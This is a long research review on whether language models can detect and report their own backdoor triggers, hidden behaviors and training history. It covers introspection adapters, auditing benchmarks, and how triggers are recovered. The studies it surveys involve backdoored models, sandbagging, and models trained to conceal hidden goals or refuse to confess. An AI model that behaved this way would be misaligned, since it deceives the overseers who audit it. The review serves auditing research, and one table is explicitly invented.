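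Reversal training tries to fix this by adding a flipped copy of each example, in which the model sees the reply and has to produce the prompt. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley and colleagues found this effective on large models such as GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues tried it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They allowed each model several guesses and scored the best one by its overlap with the real trigger,

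|s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|,

which is the number of elements that the guess *s′* shares with the trigger *s*, divided by the number of elements in either. A guess that contained one word of a two-word trigger and one wrong word would score 1/3. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0. After reversal training, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses.

### Rewarding guesses that work

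Shen and colleagues then added a stage of reinforcement learning. They told the model what a backdoor is and what harmful behavior to expect, and asked it to reason about itself and propose a trigger. They inserted each proposal into ten other prompts and checked how often the poisoned model misbehaved. Proposals that caused misbehavior more often received a higher reward, and short proposals received a bonus. The researchers did not use the real trigger to calculate the rewards.

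In tests on five backdoors, with five guesses allowed, the models scored at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it. One of the lower scores understates how well the model did, because it had found a shortened version of the trigger that also worked.

Shen and colleagues call this self-awareness and compare its sudden appearance to an "aha" moment. In four of the five cases, rewards jumped from near zero to a high level within a short stretch of training. But trial and error could produce the same jump. Once a guess works, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat it, whether or not the guess came from self-knowledge. Successful guesses were so rare at first that the researchers stored the promising ones and fed them back into later rounds.

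Luck alone does not explain the results either. One trigger was four nonsense words in a fixed order, which a blind search would be very unlikely to find, yet the trained model scored at least 0.54 on it. The model was probably drawing on something it had learned, most likely from the reversal training, in which it had practiced writing prompts that contained the trigger. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a tendency that was too weak to show up in 200 guesses.

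Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same rewards to a second model that had never seen the poisoned data, while still testing its guesses on the poisoned model. If the second model found the triggers just as quickly, there would be no reason to credit the first with self-knowledge.

The fifth case, a model that wrote vulnerable code after a trigger, improved more gradually. It found many phrases that also made it write vulnerable code but were not the trigger planted in its training data. The reward could not distinguish these phrases from the planted trigger.

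Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to retrain a model whose trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The retraining reduced how often the trigger worked from 79% to 5%. Retraining with the guesses the model made before reinforcement learning reduced it only to 74%.

### Recognizing a trigger in the prompt

A model may be able to identify its trigger when the prompt contains it, even if it could not describe the trigger otherwise. *Backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this on Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The researchers trained versions of it to give harmful answers only when the prompt contained a trigger, which was Singapore, the year 2026 or the greeting "heyyy". The training examples contained no written reasoning, so they could not have taught the model to discuss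 the trigger.

The researchers then checked how often the model's reasoning mentioned the trigger's influence when the trigger had worked. It did 100% of the time for Singapore, 25% for 2026 and 60% for "heyyy". In one case, the model reasoned that "heyyy" meant the user wanted the worst possible option.

A model that detects that it is choosing a harmful answer might attribute the choice to anything odd in the prompt. To test for this, the researchers trained Qwen3 on one trigger, then put that trigger and another possible one in the same prompt. Its explanations mostly discussed the trigger it was trained on. A version trained on the other trigger mostly discussed that one instead. This is good evidence that what the model writes about the trigger depends on its training. A smaller model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs failed the same test.

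The model correctly linked Singapore to its harmful answer but explained the link with an invented reason, that fraud and corruption might be acceptable there. The behavior was less common when the researchers used subtly bad medical advice instead of openly harmful answers, and with that data they managed to plant only the country trigger.

These results are compatible with the failures on smaller models. When the trigger is in the prompt, the model can use the trigger's effect on its own processing as it reasons, whereas otherwise it would have to recall the trigger from memory. Monitoring a model's reasoning could therefore expose a backdoor once somebody has activated it, but would not help an auditor who doesn't know which trigger to try.

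### One adapter for many models

Researchers can also train models to report what they have learned. Training a single model to describe its own backdoor would only teach it to repeat a sentence, so researchers can instead train one adapter on many models with different behaviors, then apply it to a model that was not used in training.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed an early version of this method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to work a different topic into its answers whenever the prompt began with a certain code. One copy, for example, compared language models to basketball stars. They then trained one adapter on 4,660 of the copies, so that each would name its topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?", and tested the adapter on the remaining 100.

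An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real topic. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the copies directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did about as well as an outsider who knew the code and could use it in all 20 questions. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it had not just learned to respond to the codes.

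However, Goel and colleagues found two limits. First, their adapters did not transfer between kinds of behavior. They trained a second adapter on model copies that had each learned to write news stories from 100 stories about one event. This adapter could give a headline for the event. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, little better than asking the models directly.

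The adapters also could not learn to report triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to give the three-digit code that switched on the behavior, it failed on all 100 test copies for each of five models. Random guessing would average about 0.5 correct answers in those 500 attempts. They tentatively suggest that working back to a trigger is harder than finding the behavior it switches on. Similarly, if a program checks a password by scrambling it and comparing the result with a stored value, anyone who reads the program can see what it does when the password is right but cannot easily recover the password.

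*Introspection Adapters* scales up this method. The researchers built 682 models with known behaviors in eight categories. Some made odd references in every answer, some played harmful characters, and some followed a simple rule when making decisions. Others had backdoors or deliberately answered certain questions wrongly unless the prompt included a password. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and most of the results come from an adapter trained on six of the eight categories.

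For each model, the researchers wrote general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, and answers that described its behavior in the first person. Training minimizes

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M, Δᵢ, A)].

Here *M* is the original model, Δᵢ is the fine-tuning that gives model *i* its behavior, *x* is a question and *y* is the correct description. E is the average over models and questions. Training changes only the introspection adapter *A*. The loss is small when the model gives the correct description a high probability.

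All the models share the same adapter *A*, but the correct answer to a question differs from model to model. *A* therefore cannot do well by storing one answer. The information that distinguishes a model that downplays fire risks from one that mentions tidal pools has to come from Δᵢ.

After this stage, the adapter still made models describe behaviors they did not have. To reduce these invented reports, the researchers added a second stage using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They applied the adapter to the 10% of models they had kept out of the first stage, and an AI judge scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. In each pair, the preferred description scored at least 7, and the other scored at least two points lower. Some pairs contrasted the true description with a description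 of an unrelated behavior. The second stage improved accuracy both on the kinds of behavior in the training set and on new ones.

### How well the adapters work

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors such as secretly promoting a country's interests. Its developers had trained these models not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model by talking to it and using one additional tool, then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals.

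The 59% measures how often an investigator using the adapter finds the behavior, not how often the model describes itself correctly. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but this is a lenient standard because one correct description among many wrong ones is enough.

Larger models benefited more from the adapters. With an adapter, the share of correct descriptions on new behaviors from the categories used in training rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

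Training on more kinds of behavior also helped, though mostly with behaviors similar to those in training. In a separate comparison on the 14-billion-parameter model, training on seven categories instead of one raised accuracy on new behaviors of the same kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then leveled off. The adapters transferred further than those of Goel and colleagues, but at this model size they still missed most unfamiliar behaviors.

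The adapters also have a high false-positive rate. On a model with none of the behaviors from the training set, they tend to produce descriptions of those behaviors anyway, especially on the original model. In one test, claims of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) appeared in 33.0% of answers from two models that did sandbag and 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that did not. The sandbagging models' answers also tended to get the details wrong. For instance, they described answering questions on current events incorrectly without a password, a kind of claim that came from the adapter's training examples.

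These failures limit what an auditor can learn from a single report. Suppose that 5% of the models under review sandbag, and that claims of sandbagging occur at the two rates above. If 1,000 models each gave one answer, the 50 sandbagging models would produce about 17 true claims and the other 950 about 150 false ones, so only about one claim in ten would be true. Asking each model many questions and comparing how often the models' answers claim sandbagging would help if the false-positive rate were similar for all models.

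The results on triggers are mixed. The training set included backdoors with triggers that could be described, such as adding mistakes only when asked to fix spelling, and the correct descriptions mentioned these triggers. But the main scoring rule accepted any description of the right kind of behavior, even if it left out details, so the accuracy figures do not show how often the models named a trigger.

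A more informative test used nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. Using a summary of the adapter's outputs, the researchers identified the harmful compliance 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The outputs never mentioned the cipher. The researchers note that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, so the models had never learned to produce it. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model unable to write its trigger for a similar reason.

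Another test used a model whose developers had trained it to have dozens of related habits that served a hidden goal. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2 without it, but it never stated the goal.

### Side effects in public models

In all these experiments, researchers chose a behavior, trained it into a model and then asked about it. Developers often worry more about unintended changes, such as a customer-service model becoming more willing to help with fraud. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested whether adapters can report such changes.

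They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. Their owners had trained them for a variety of purposes, which need not have had anything to do with safety. The researchers gave each model and its original version 1,523 harmful requests on 13 topics, such as weapons, malware and fraud, and an AI judge scored the replies from 1 (least compliant) to 5. The safety shift of model *i* on topic *c* is

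Δe = e_c(Mᵢ) − e_c(M₀),

where e_c is the average score on that topic and M₀ is the original model. A positive shift means that fine-tuning made the model riskier. The researchers counted shifts smaller than 0.08 in either direction as no change.

They trained adapters to make the models report whether fine-tuning had made them safer, riskier or neither on a given topic. Besides a standard introspection adapter, they tried one that receives the original layer's output and the change fine-tuning made to it as separate inputs. They compared both adapters with asking the model directly, always giving the most common answer in the training data, and using a probe (a simple classifier trained on the fine-tuned models' activations). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

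| Test | Most common answer | Model alone | Probe | Standard adapter | Adapter with separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, Qwen | 64.6 | 12.9 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| New models, Gemma | 53.7 | 29.4 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| New topics, Qwen | 43.7 | 26.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| New topics, Gemma | 45.0 | 23.2 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| New models and topics, Qwen | 48.4 | 22.3 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
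| New models and topics, Gemma | 51.0 | 31.8 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The adapters clearly beat the models' own untrained answers, but those were worse than choosing among the three options at random. The standard adapter did worse than always giving the most common answer in three of the six tests. The adapter with separate inputs beat that baseline in all six, but by less than one percentage point on new Gemma models and new topics.

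Accuracy can also overstate how good a predictor is if it nearly always gives the most common answer. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving each of the three answers equal weight. In the hardest Gemma test, always giving the most common answer scores 22.5, and the adapter with separate inputs scored 26.3, so it was not much better at telling safer models from riskier ones. The standard adapter had lower accuracy but scored 36.7.

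The results are best when the adapter is tested on new topics with models it saw in training. An adapter could do well on this test by learning that a particular model had become riskier in general and applying that to the new topics. The tests on new models are closer to what an auditor would need, but they used only about a tenth of the 213 models.

Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the classification results do not show a practical advantage over a probe. They see written reports, which a probe cannot produce, as the adapters' main benefit. With an adapter, the models' descriptions of how they had changed matched the measured changes better in all six tests, according to an AI judge. One such description might be that a model still refuses to write malware but now explains more about how attacks work. These reports are promising for deciding what to test next, though an auditor would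 still have to run the tests.

### Existing knowledge or a learned decoder

An introspection adapter might bring out self-knowledge that the fine-tuned model already has but does not report. Or it might learn to translate the internal traces of fine-tuning into words. Those traces would not show that the model knew about the behavior, just as an X-ray can reveal a fracture that the patient did not know about.

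*Introspection Adapters* argues for the first explanation, mainly because very small adapters work. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even a fixed vector added in one layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as frequent as they were without an adapter. Because this vector is the same for every model and every input, it cannot contain a rule for translating one internal pattern into "fire risks" and another into "tidal pools", so the rest of the model must do the translating. The researchers suggest that the vector puts the model into a kind of introspective mode.

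However, the fixed vector explains only a small part of the adapters' success. If the rate without an adapter is below 10%, as in the comparison of model sizes, 2.38 times that rate is still below 24%. A full adapter did much better, and some of the difference could come from decoding that the adapter itself learned.

The adapters can also describe behaviors that were not in their training set, which they could not do if they had only memorized links between internal patterns and phrases. They must be using the model's existing links between its representations and words, much as the gambling model's shift toward risk makes the word "risk" more probable. When the researchers converted the fine-tuned models' activations into words, they found signs of the trained behavior even without an adapter, which further supports this explanation.

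Another experiment tested whether adapters respond only to recent fine-tuning. The researchers took two AuditBench models that never admitted to their hidden behaviors and used each as the original model for a new set of fine-tuned models. They then trained an adapter to report the new behaviors but not the hidden one. With the adapter applied, the two AuditBench models described their hidden behaviors in 8% and 10% of answers. When the hidden behavior came from fine-tuning after the adapter's training, the rates were 22% and 26%. An adapter that only decoded differences from the original model would have had nothing to decode in the AuditBench models themselves. The results suggest that such differences help the adapter but are not all it relies on.

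The evidence for a learned decoder comes mainly from the adapters' failures. Goel and colleagues' topic adapter failed on news stories, where it should have worked if it had switched on a general ability to report what the model had learned. The false reports also closely resemble the adapter's training examples, including the passwords in the claims about sandbagging. When the researchers added models with harmless helpful characters to the training, correct reports on the misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. They suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. The added examples changed what the adapter led the models to say, although they would not have changed the models' existing knowledge of themselves.

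*Can LLMs Introspect?* studies only models without this kind of training, because fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for the particular task instead of revealing a general capacity. It also points out that using internal states to produce an answer is not enough for introspection. A model that judges whether a film review is positive relies on its internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody would say it is introspecting about that representation.

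Yoshida and colleagues' probe often did about as well as the adapters, so much of the information about safety shifts must be present in the fine-tuned models' activations. But the probe is a small classifier that the researchers trained on labeled examples, so its success does not show that the models have self-knowledge. The adapters could also have succeeded by learning to extract this information from the activations.

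They also looked for which parts of the model determine its answer. They took ten pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer and one riskier on the same topic, and had each model begin its answer with "I became slightly". Then they copied activations from one model to the other and measured how far the next word shifted between "safer" and "riskier". Copying the outputs of the original model's weights in late layers had the largest effect, and copying the adapter's own outputs there had a smaller one. This fits the view that the adapter relies on mechanisms the model already had. But the adapter's changes in earlier layers also affect the inputs to those late layers, so the experiment cannot show where the decoding happens.

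Both explanations are probably partly right. Fine-tuning would leave information about a behavior in a form that the model can already connect with words, and the adapter would learn when and how to express it, along with some expectations about which behaviors are likely. *Introspection Adapters* does not claim that the result is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

Which explanation is correct affects how an auditor should treat a model that reports nothing unusual. If the adapter only made models report information they already had, a clean report would be good evidence that there was nothing to find. If it partly works as a decoder, it may miss behaviors unlike those in its training set. The low AuditBench scores on the 14-billion-parameter model suggest that this often happens, so a clean report is weak evidence that a model has no such behaviors.

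## Whether a model can say which training produced a disposition

With or without an adapter, the models in these experiments mostly describe what they do now. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites the work on learned behaviors, realignment and backdoors as evidence that models can recognize what training has done to them. It then suggests that a model that denies having experiences may be reporting that developers trained it to deny them. To report that, the model would have to know that training changed it or caused the denial, but a model that calls itself harmful or names its trigger has described only its present behavior.

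### Direct tests

A direct test would be to give several models the same disposition through different training, then ask each model which training it received. A search of recent preprints found no such test, although one may exist. It also found no experiment in which fine-tuned models, without extra training in self-report, had to pick out their own dataset from several candidates. Some experiments come fairly close to these designs.

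The oldest tests are quizzes about how a model was made. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that GPT-4 scored 85% on two-choice questions published by Anthropic. One question is whether SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, or MNIST, a set of pictures of handwritten digits, is more applicable to the model's training. Anyone who knows that GPT-4 is a language model can answer it. Another is whether Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, or Frank Sinatra mattered more to the model's development. A good score shows that GPT-4 knows about language models and applies this knowledge to itself, but not that it knows how its training differed from that of other models.

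The closest test of the change claim altered models by quantization instead of training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the weights less precise. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) reduced four open models from 16 bits per weight to 8 and to 4. Using 240 versions of their questions, they asked each model whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had.

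Even the unaltered models could not answer reliably, so Izawa and colleagues compared their answers with those of the quantized versions. At 8 bits, the answers did not differ meaningfully. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but other models hardly changed, and the results varied widely with the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues think the changes came from damaged performance, not from awareness of the damage. Showing the models their own writing did not help.

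A simple classifier, reading activations just after the first quantized layer, could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the models apart almost perfectly. The researchers then trained one LoRA adapter across the three versions, and after about 600 steps the models could report their own precision. But the adapter failed on quantization methods it had not been trained on, and even on a familiar method with a changed setting. It had apparently learned to match particular internal patterns to labels, not to detect quantization in general.

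This result is a reason not to assume that a model can report whatever an outsider can read in its activations. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning. Unlike rounding errors, a shift toward risk has an obvious connection with some words, so a model might report the shift even if it fails to detect rounding errors.

Yoshida and colleagues partly tested the change claim after real fine-tuning by asking public models whether fine-tuning had made them safer, riskier or neither. Without an adapter, the models did worse than chance. Here too, the researchers told the models about the fine-tuning and asked only for the direction of its effect.

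*Latent Introspection* (2026) contains a better form of question. In the prompt, researchers tell the model that in half the trials they will use a version of its weights fine-tuned to favor some concept, and that in the other half they will leave the weights unchanged. They then ask whether it detects the fine-tuning. A model that always said yes would be wrong half the time, so this wording can test whether the model notices a change. However, the paper labels the wording "Incorrect Target" because the experiment injects concepts into the model's activations. A model that answered yes after an injection would correctly report a change but mistake it for fine-tuning.

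### What the question already tells the model

Most experiments have no control trials of this kind. The question from Bozoukov and colleagues begins "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way", so the model is told that it was changed and only has to choose whether that behavior is taking risks or avoiding them.

A model steered with a vector instead of fine-tuned would have the same answers to choose from. Bozoukov and colleagues call their listed questions representative and do not say whether they scored this one. When they added a vector to Gemma-2-9B, 100% of its answers about risk counted as self-aware. If this question was among those scored, the steered model must have been marked correct for naming the direction in which they had fine-tuned it, even though they had not fine-tuned it and its weights were those of the original model.

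This is an inference from their tables that they do not discuss. If it is right, a model can correctly answer a question about its training even when that training never took place. The answer depends on the vector, and the model does not challenge the false statement about its past.

The other risk questions don't mention the past, so they avoid telling the model that it changed. But an answer such as "Risk-seeking" then doesn't mention a change either. The questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list for insecure code and the secret words also don't ask about a change.

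In Goel and colleagues' models, the topic of the training examples was also the topic the model had learned to bring up. A model could therefore answer their question, "What topic were you trained on?", correctly by reporting only what it tends to talk about, even though the question seems to call for a claim about the content of the training examples. To tell these two kinds of report apart, researchers would need training examples whose subject differs from the disposition they produce.

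A fair question about change is hard to word. An unaltered control could truthfully answer yes to "Have you been fine-tuned?", because developers fine-tune every chat model before release. Researchers have to ask about a later alteration, and ask altered and unaltered copies the same question. If 70% of the altered copies said that someone had changed their attitude to risk, but 65% of the unaltered copies said so too, the answers would be weak evidence that the models could detect the change.

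### A hidden goal and the training behind it

The model that reported 16 of its 52 habits with an introspection adapter never reported the goal they served, which looks like direct evidence that models cannot report the causes of their behavior. According to *Introspection Adapters*, the model's developers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores replies during training. For example, if a reward model overrated replies that ended with a poem, a model trained this way would learn to end its replies with poems. The developers trained it on documents and on demonstrations of such habits, and also trained it to conceal its objective.

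The researchers asked the model 100 general questions about itself. They concluded from its answers that current adapters can bring out many of a model's behaviors without necessarily bringing out the root cause.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between several possible reasons for the omission. The model had been trained to conceal this objective. The adapter had learned from models with one reportable behavior each, so it had no examples of naming an aim that ties many behaviors together. The model may also have acquired 52 habits without any such aim to report.

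"Root cause" here means a goal, which is part of the model's current state. Whether "I try to please the reward model" is true doesn't depend on what produced that goal. Other statements are about training content, such as "I read documents about the reward model's biases", or about a training event, such as "My developers trained me again after I had become a chat model". A model could know its goal without knowing where it came from, or know what documents it had read without having noticed how they had changed its goals. The researchers graded the answers for admitted habits, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model could have described its training.

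The developers directly trained 15 of the 16 habits, and the model picked up the other by generalizing. This suggests that the model's reports follow its habits more closely than they follow its demonstrations, but the evidence is not conclusive because its training documents might have described the generalized habit. In a second case, the adapter led models to name the behavior their training had produced but not the distinctive feature of the training data.

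### The argument from lost information

There is also a general argument that a model could not know which training gave it a disposition. Suppose that fine-tuning on a dataset *D* produces an internal shift *s*, and that the model's answer *r* to a question *q* depends only on that shift:

s = f(D) and r = g(s, q).

If two datasets produce the same shift, so that f(D₁) = f(D₂), the model must answer every question the same way after training on either one. Rewording the question therefore cannot help identify which dataset was used. Similarly, someone who knows only that two dice add up to seven cannot tell whether they showed three and four or one and six.

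The argument has two premises, that different datasets produce the same shift and that the report depends on nothing else.

Different datasets can produce the same behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find 6,575 datasets that each produced one of 8 behaviors (about 800 datasets per behavior), such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. Most had around 150 examples, and the researchers selected for datasets that read like ordinary training data. But two models can behave alike for different internal reasons, so this does not establish that the datasets changed the models in the same way.

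Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on examples that seemed to have nothing to do with pandas, and the rate at which it named the panda as its favorite animal rose from 13.4% to 30.0%. They also averaged the original model's activations over the same examples. Adding this average to the original model's activations as it answered raised the rate to 25.8% without any training. The examples therefore pushed the model's activations toward pandas without mentioning them. A model that reported this shift would say that it liked pandas, which would be true but would reveal nothing about what the examples contained.

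The method was not always so accurate. Training on another dataset raised the model's preference for Ronald Reagan from 9.4% to 98.4%, but the method predicted only 22.0%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added average and kept the best result, which makes the successes look somewhat better than they are. Their results show that an activation shift can carry a trait without carrying the subject of the data, but the average doesn't account for all the effects of training.

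Taken strictly, the first premise is almost certainly false, because two datasets will hardly ever leave a model with exactly the same weights. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes a separate network trained to tell from a model's weights alone which of them fine-tuning had updated. It did this better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Models also memorize some of their training text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data led it to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

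Later training can make pretraining data harder to recover. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), researchers retrieved 54.9% of the extractable pretraining data from one code model before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterward.

Some internal differences between models give no clue to their training data. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that steering vectors trained for the same function differed from one random seed to another, and a difference caused by the seed can't show which examples the model saw. An internal shift helps identify the dataset only if it varies with the dataset.

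Narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces in a model's activations that reveal what it was trained for. Minder and colleagues showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. An AI agent then had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from the results.

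The agent could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 models, and for 82% when it sent no prompts. A second agent, which could only talk to the models, identified the purpose for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent produced a detailed description for 30% of the models, and the second for only 1%.

One of the 33 models had been trained on risky financial advice. The words recovered from its activations included "stocks", "options" and "investments", so the trace reflected the subject of the training as well as its effect on the model. A model that had learned the same tendency to take risks from lotteries would presumably have a different trace. If so, the internal shift would differ between the two models, and the argument would fail for them.

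Another of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its trace yielded "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent concluded that the fine-tuning had used cat- and pet-centered content. The data contained no cats, so this conclusion was false, but the agent still received the top grade because it was graded only on identifying the preference. The trace showed the preference but not the content of the training data, much as the argument predicts.

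The traces also depended on how narrow the training was. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for identifying the broad purpose. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace that their method could detect. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns the simpler rule of always favoring whatever its examples have in common. Most training of deployed models is more varied than the training in these experiments, so the first premise may be closer to the truth for deployed models.

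The second premise, that the report depends only on the shift, is harder to test. Steering experiments show that a shift toward risk is enough to produce the report "risk-seeking", but they don't show that a fine-tuned model has no other information it could use. When Minder and colleagues added a scaled-up version of the activation difference to a fine-tuned model, it wrote text that closely resembled its training data. So the model can express the trace of its training in text if someone strengthens that trace.

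A model seems much less able to say which training produced a disposition when someone simply asks it. The agent that could only talk to the models mostly failed, though it could ask anything. The exception was a group of models trained to play a guessing game in which they hint at a hidden word. Minder and colleagues report that these models openly revealed that training. But a model that keeps giving hints shows the game in its replies, so it may have been describing its behavior rather than the training behind it.

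The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. After narrow fine-tuning, a model often contains information about the training examples that a description of its disposition would leave out. The evidence better supports the claim that models usually do not report this information than the claim that they cannot.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

If a model can retain information about which training produced a disposition, developers might train it to report that information. Two groups have done something like this by writing the source into the training data.

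Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) note in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that models often cannot identify where their knowledge came from. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact appearing in only one document, and gave every document an identifier. They trained a small model with 1.1 billion weights on these documents, repeating the identifier after each sentence. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite the source document, and tested it on the other half.

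When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. The identifiers contained parts of people's surnames, which could have helped, but the model still scored 39.8% with random eight-digit identifiers. Guessing among 100,000 documents would almost never succeed. However, the training had to link each fact closely to its identifier. If the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model cited poorly unless it first learned to write out the rest of the document.

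A fact with one source is easier to trace than a disposition, which usually comes from many examples together. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each whole dataset a label. They trained models on five datasets, including questions about fictitious authors and medical conversations, and added the dataset's label to each reply whenever the prompt contained a special marker. On new examples, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights gave the right label 95.9% of the time.

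A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, trained to identify the dataset from the reply, was right 98.0% of the time. The model had no advantage over an outsider on this measure. But when the researchers turned questions from two datasets into multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, the outside methods became much less accurate, while the model still gave accurate labels. Mo and colleagues take this as proof that the model has internalized where its knowledge came from.

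The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because the outside methods had to identify the dataset from only a reply such as "A", while the model also had the question. A question about a fictitious author identifies the dataset, so a fair comparison would give the outside methods the question too. The experiment shows that a model can learn to attach a source label to a subject and apply it to new questions about that subject.

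In both experiments, the training data included a name for the source. The gambling model's examples are not labeled with the dataset they belong to, so the model has no such name to learn. Mo and colleagues note that their method cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained. They also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to name the wrong source.

### A test with four histories

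The missing experiment would produce the same disposition through different kinds of training. Researchers could make 100 copies of one model equally risk-seeking, training 25 in each of four ways with different random seeds. One group would be trained on choices between lotteries, and another on documents describing the model as a gambler, as in the Pangolin experiment. A third would be trained on investment advice that favors speculative stocks, and the fourth on sequences of numbers generated by a risk-seeking copy, if such training can transmit the preference.

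The researchers would keep only copies that took the gamble at about the same rate, say in 78% to 82% of new choices. They would then show each copy short descriptions of the four kinds of training, in random order, and ask which kind it had received. They would repeat the question many times and count only each copy's most frequent answer. If all 100 copies were guessing, about 25 would be correct, and the chance of 33 or more being correct would be less than 5%.

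The table gives invented results for two kinds of model and an outside observer.

| Training that produced the taste for risk | Models that always answer "lotteries" | Models with some knowledge of their training | Outside observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between lotteries | 25 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Documents about a gambler | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Investment advice | 0 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
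| Number sequences | 0 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Total | 25 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Models that always answer "lotteries" have no information about their own training. They detect their preference for gambles and give the most natural explanation for it. They would still score 100% in an experiment that included only the first group. A correct answer from a model trained on lotteries is therefore poor evidence that it can identify its training, so the other three groups are needed.

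The outside observer should be the original model, because it is the model most similar to the copies. It would read each copy's answers to a wide range of questions and choose among the same four descriptions. Answers about lotteries alone would not be enough, because copies that gamble equally often may differ in other ways. In *Forty Questions* (2026), forty one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color" were enough to identify, 92.5% of the time, which of 94 models had given them. A copy trained on investment advice might likewise mention shares when asked to name a hobby.

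If the observer scored about 45 as well, the copies would have shown nothing that their behavior did not already reveal. Such a result has a precedent. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models were about as good at spotting alterations in another model's written reasoning as in their own, which suggests that they were relying on a general ability to recognize odd reasoning. In the invented results, the copies lead the observer by 19 points. The standard error of that difference is

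√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.26 × 0.74/100) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 points, if the two sets of answers are independent. A lead of nearly three standard errors would be good evidence that the copies had information about their training that the observer lacked.

Another group of copies could have a steering vector and no additional training. Every copy would then have "none of these" as a fifth option, which would make chance 20%. If the steered copies chose one of the four kinds of training as often as the trained copies did, the models would not be distinguishing a training event from its effect.

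The test is meant to distinguish remembering from inferring. A woman with a Glasgow accent may say she grew up in Glasgow because she remembers the streets and the school. If she had lost her memory, she could still infer it from her accent, and she would usually be right. But if she had grown up in Lima with a Glaswegian nanny, she would get the answer wrong by relying on her accent instead of her memory. Similarly, a model that infers its training from its disposition will give the same answer whichever training produced that disposition, whereas a report that draws on the training itself should change with the training.

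In an intermediate case, a copy trained on investment advice might notice its tendency to think of stocks and conclude that its examples were about finance. This would still be an inference, though from better evidence than its preference for risk. If the tendency showed in its answers, the observer could draw the same conclusion. If it showed only in the copy's activations, the copy would have an advantage, and whether to call that memory would be partly a matter of definition.

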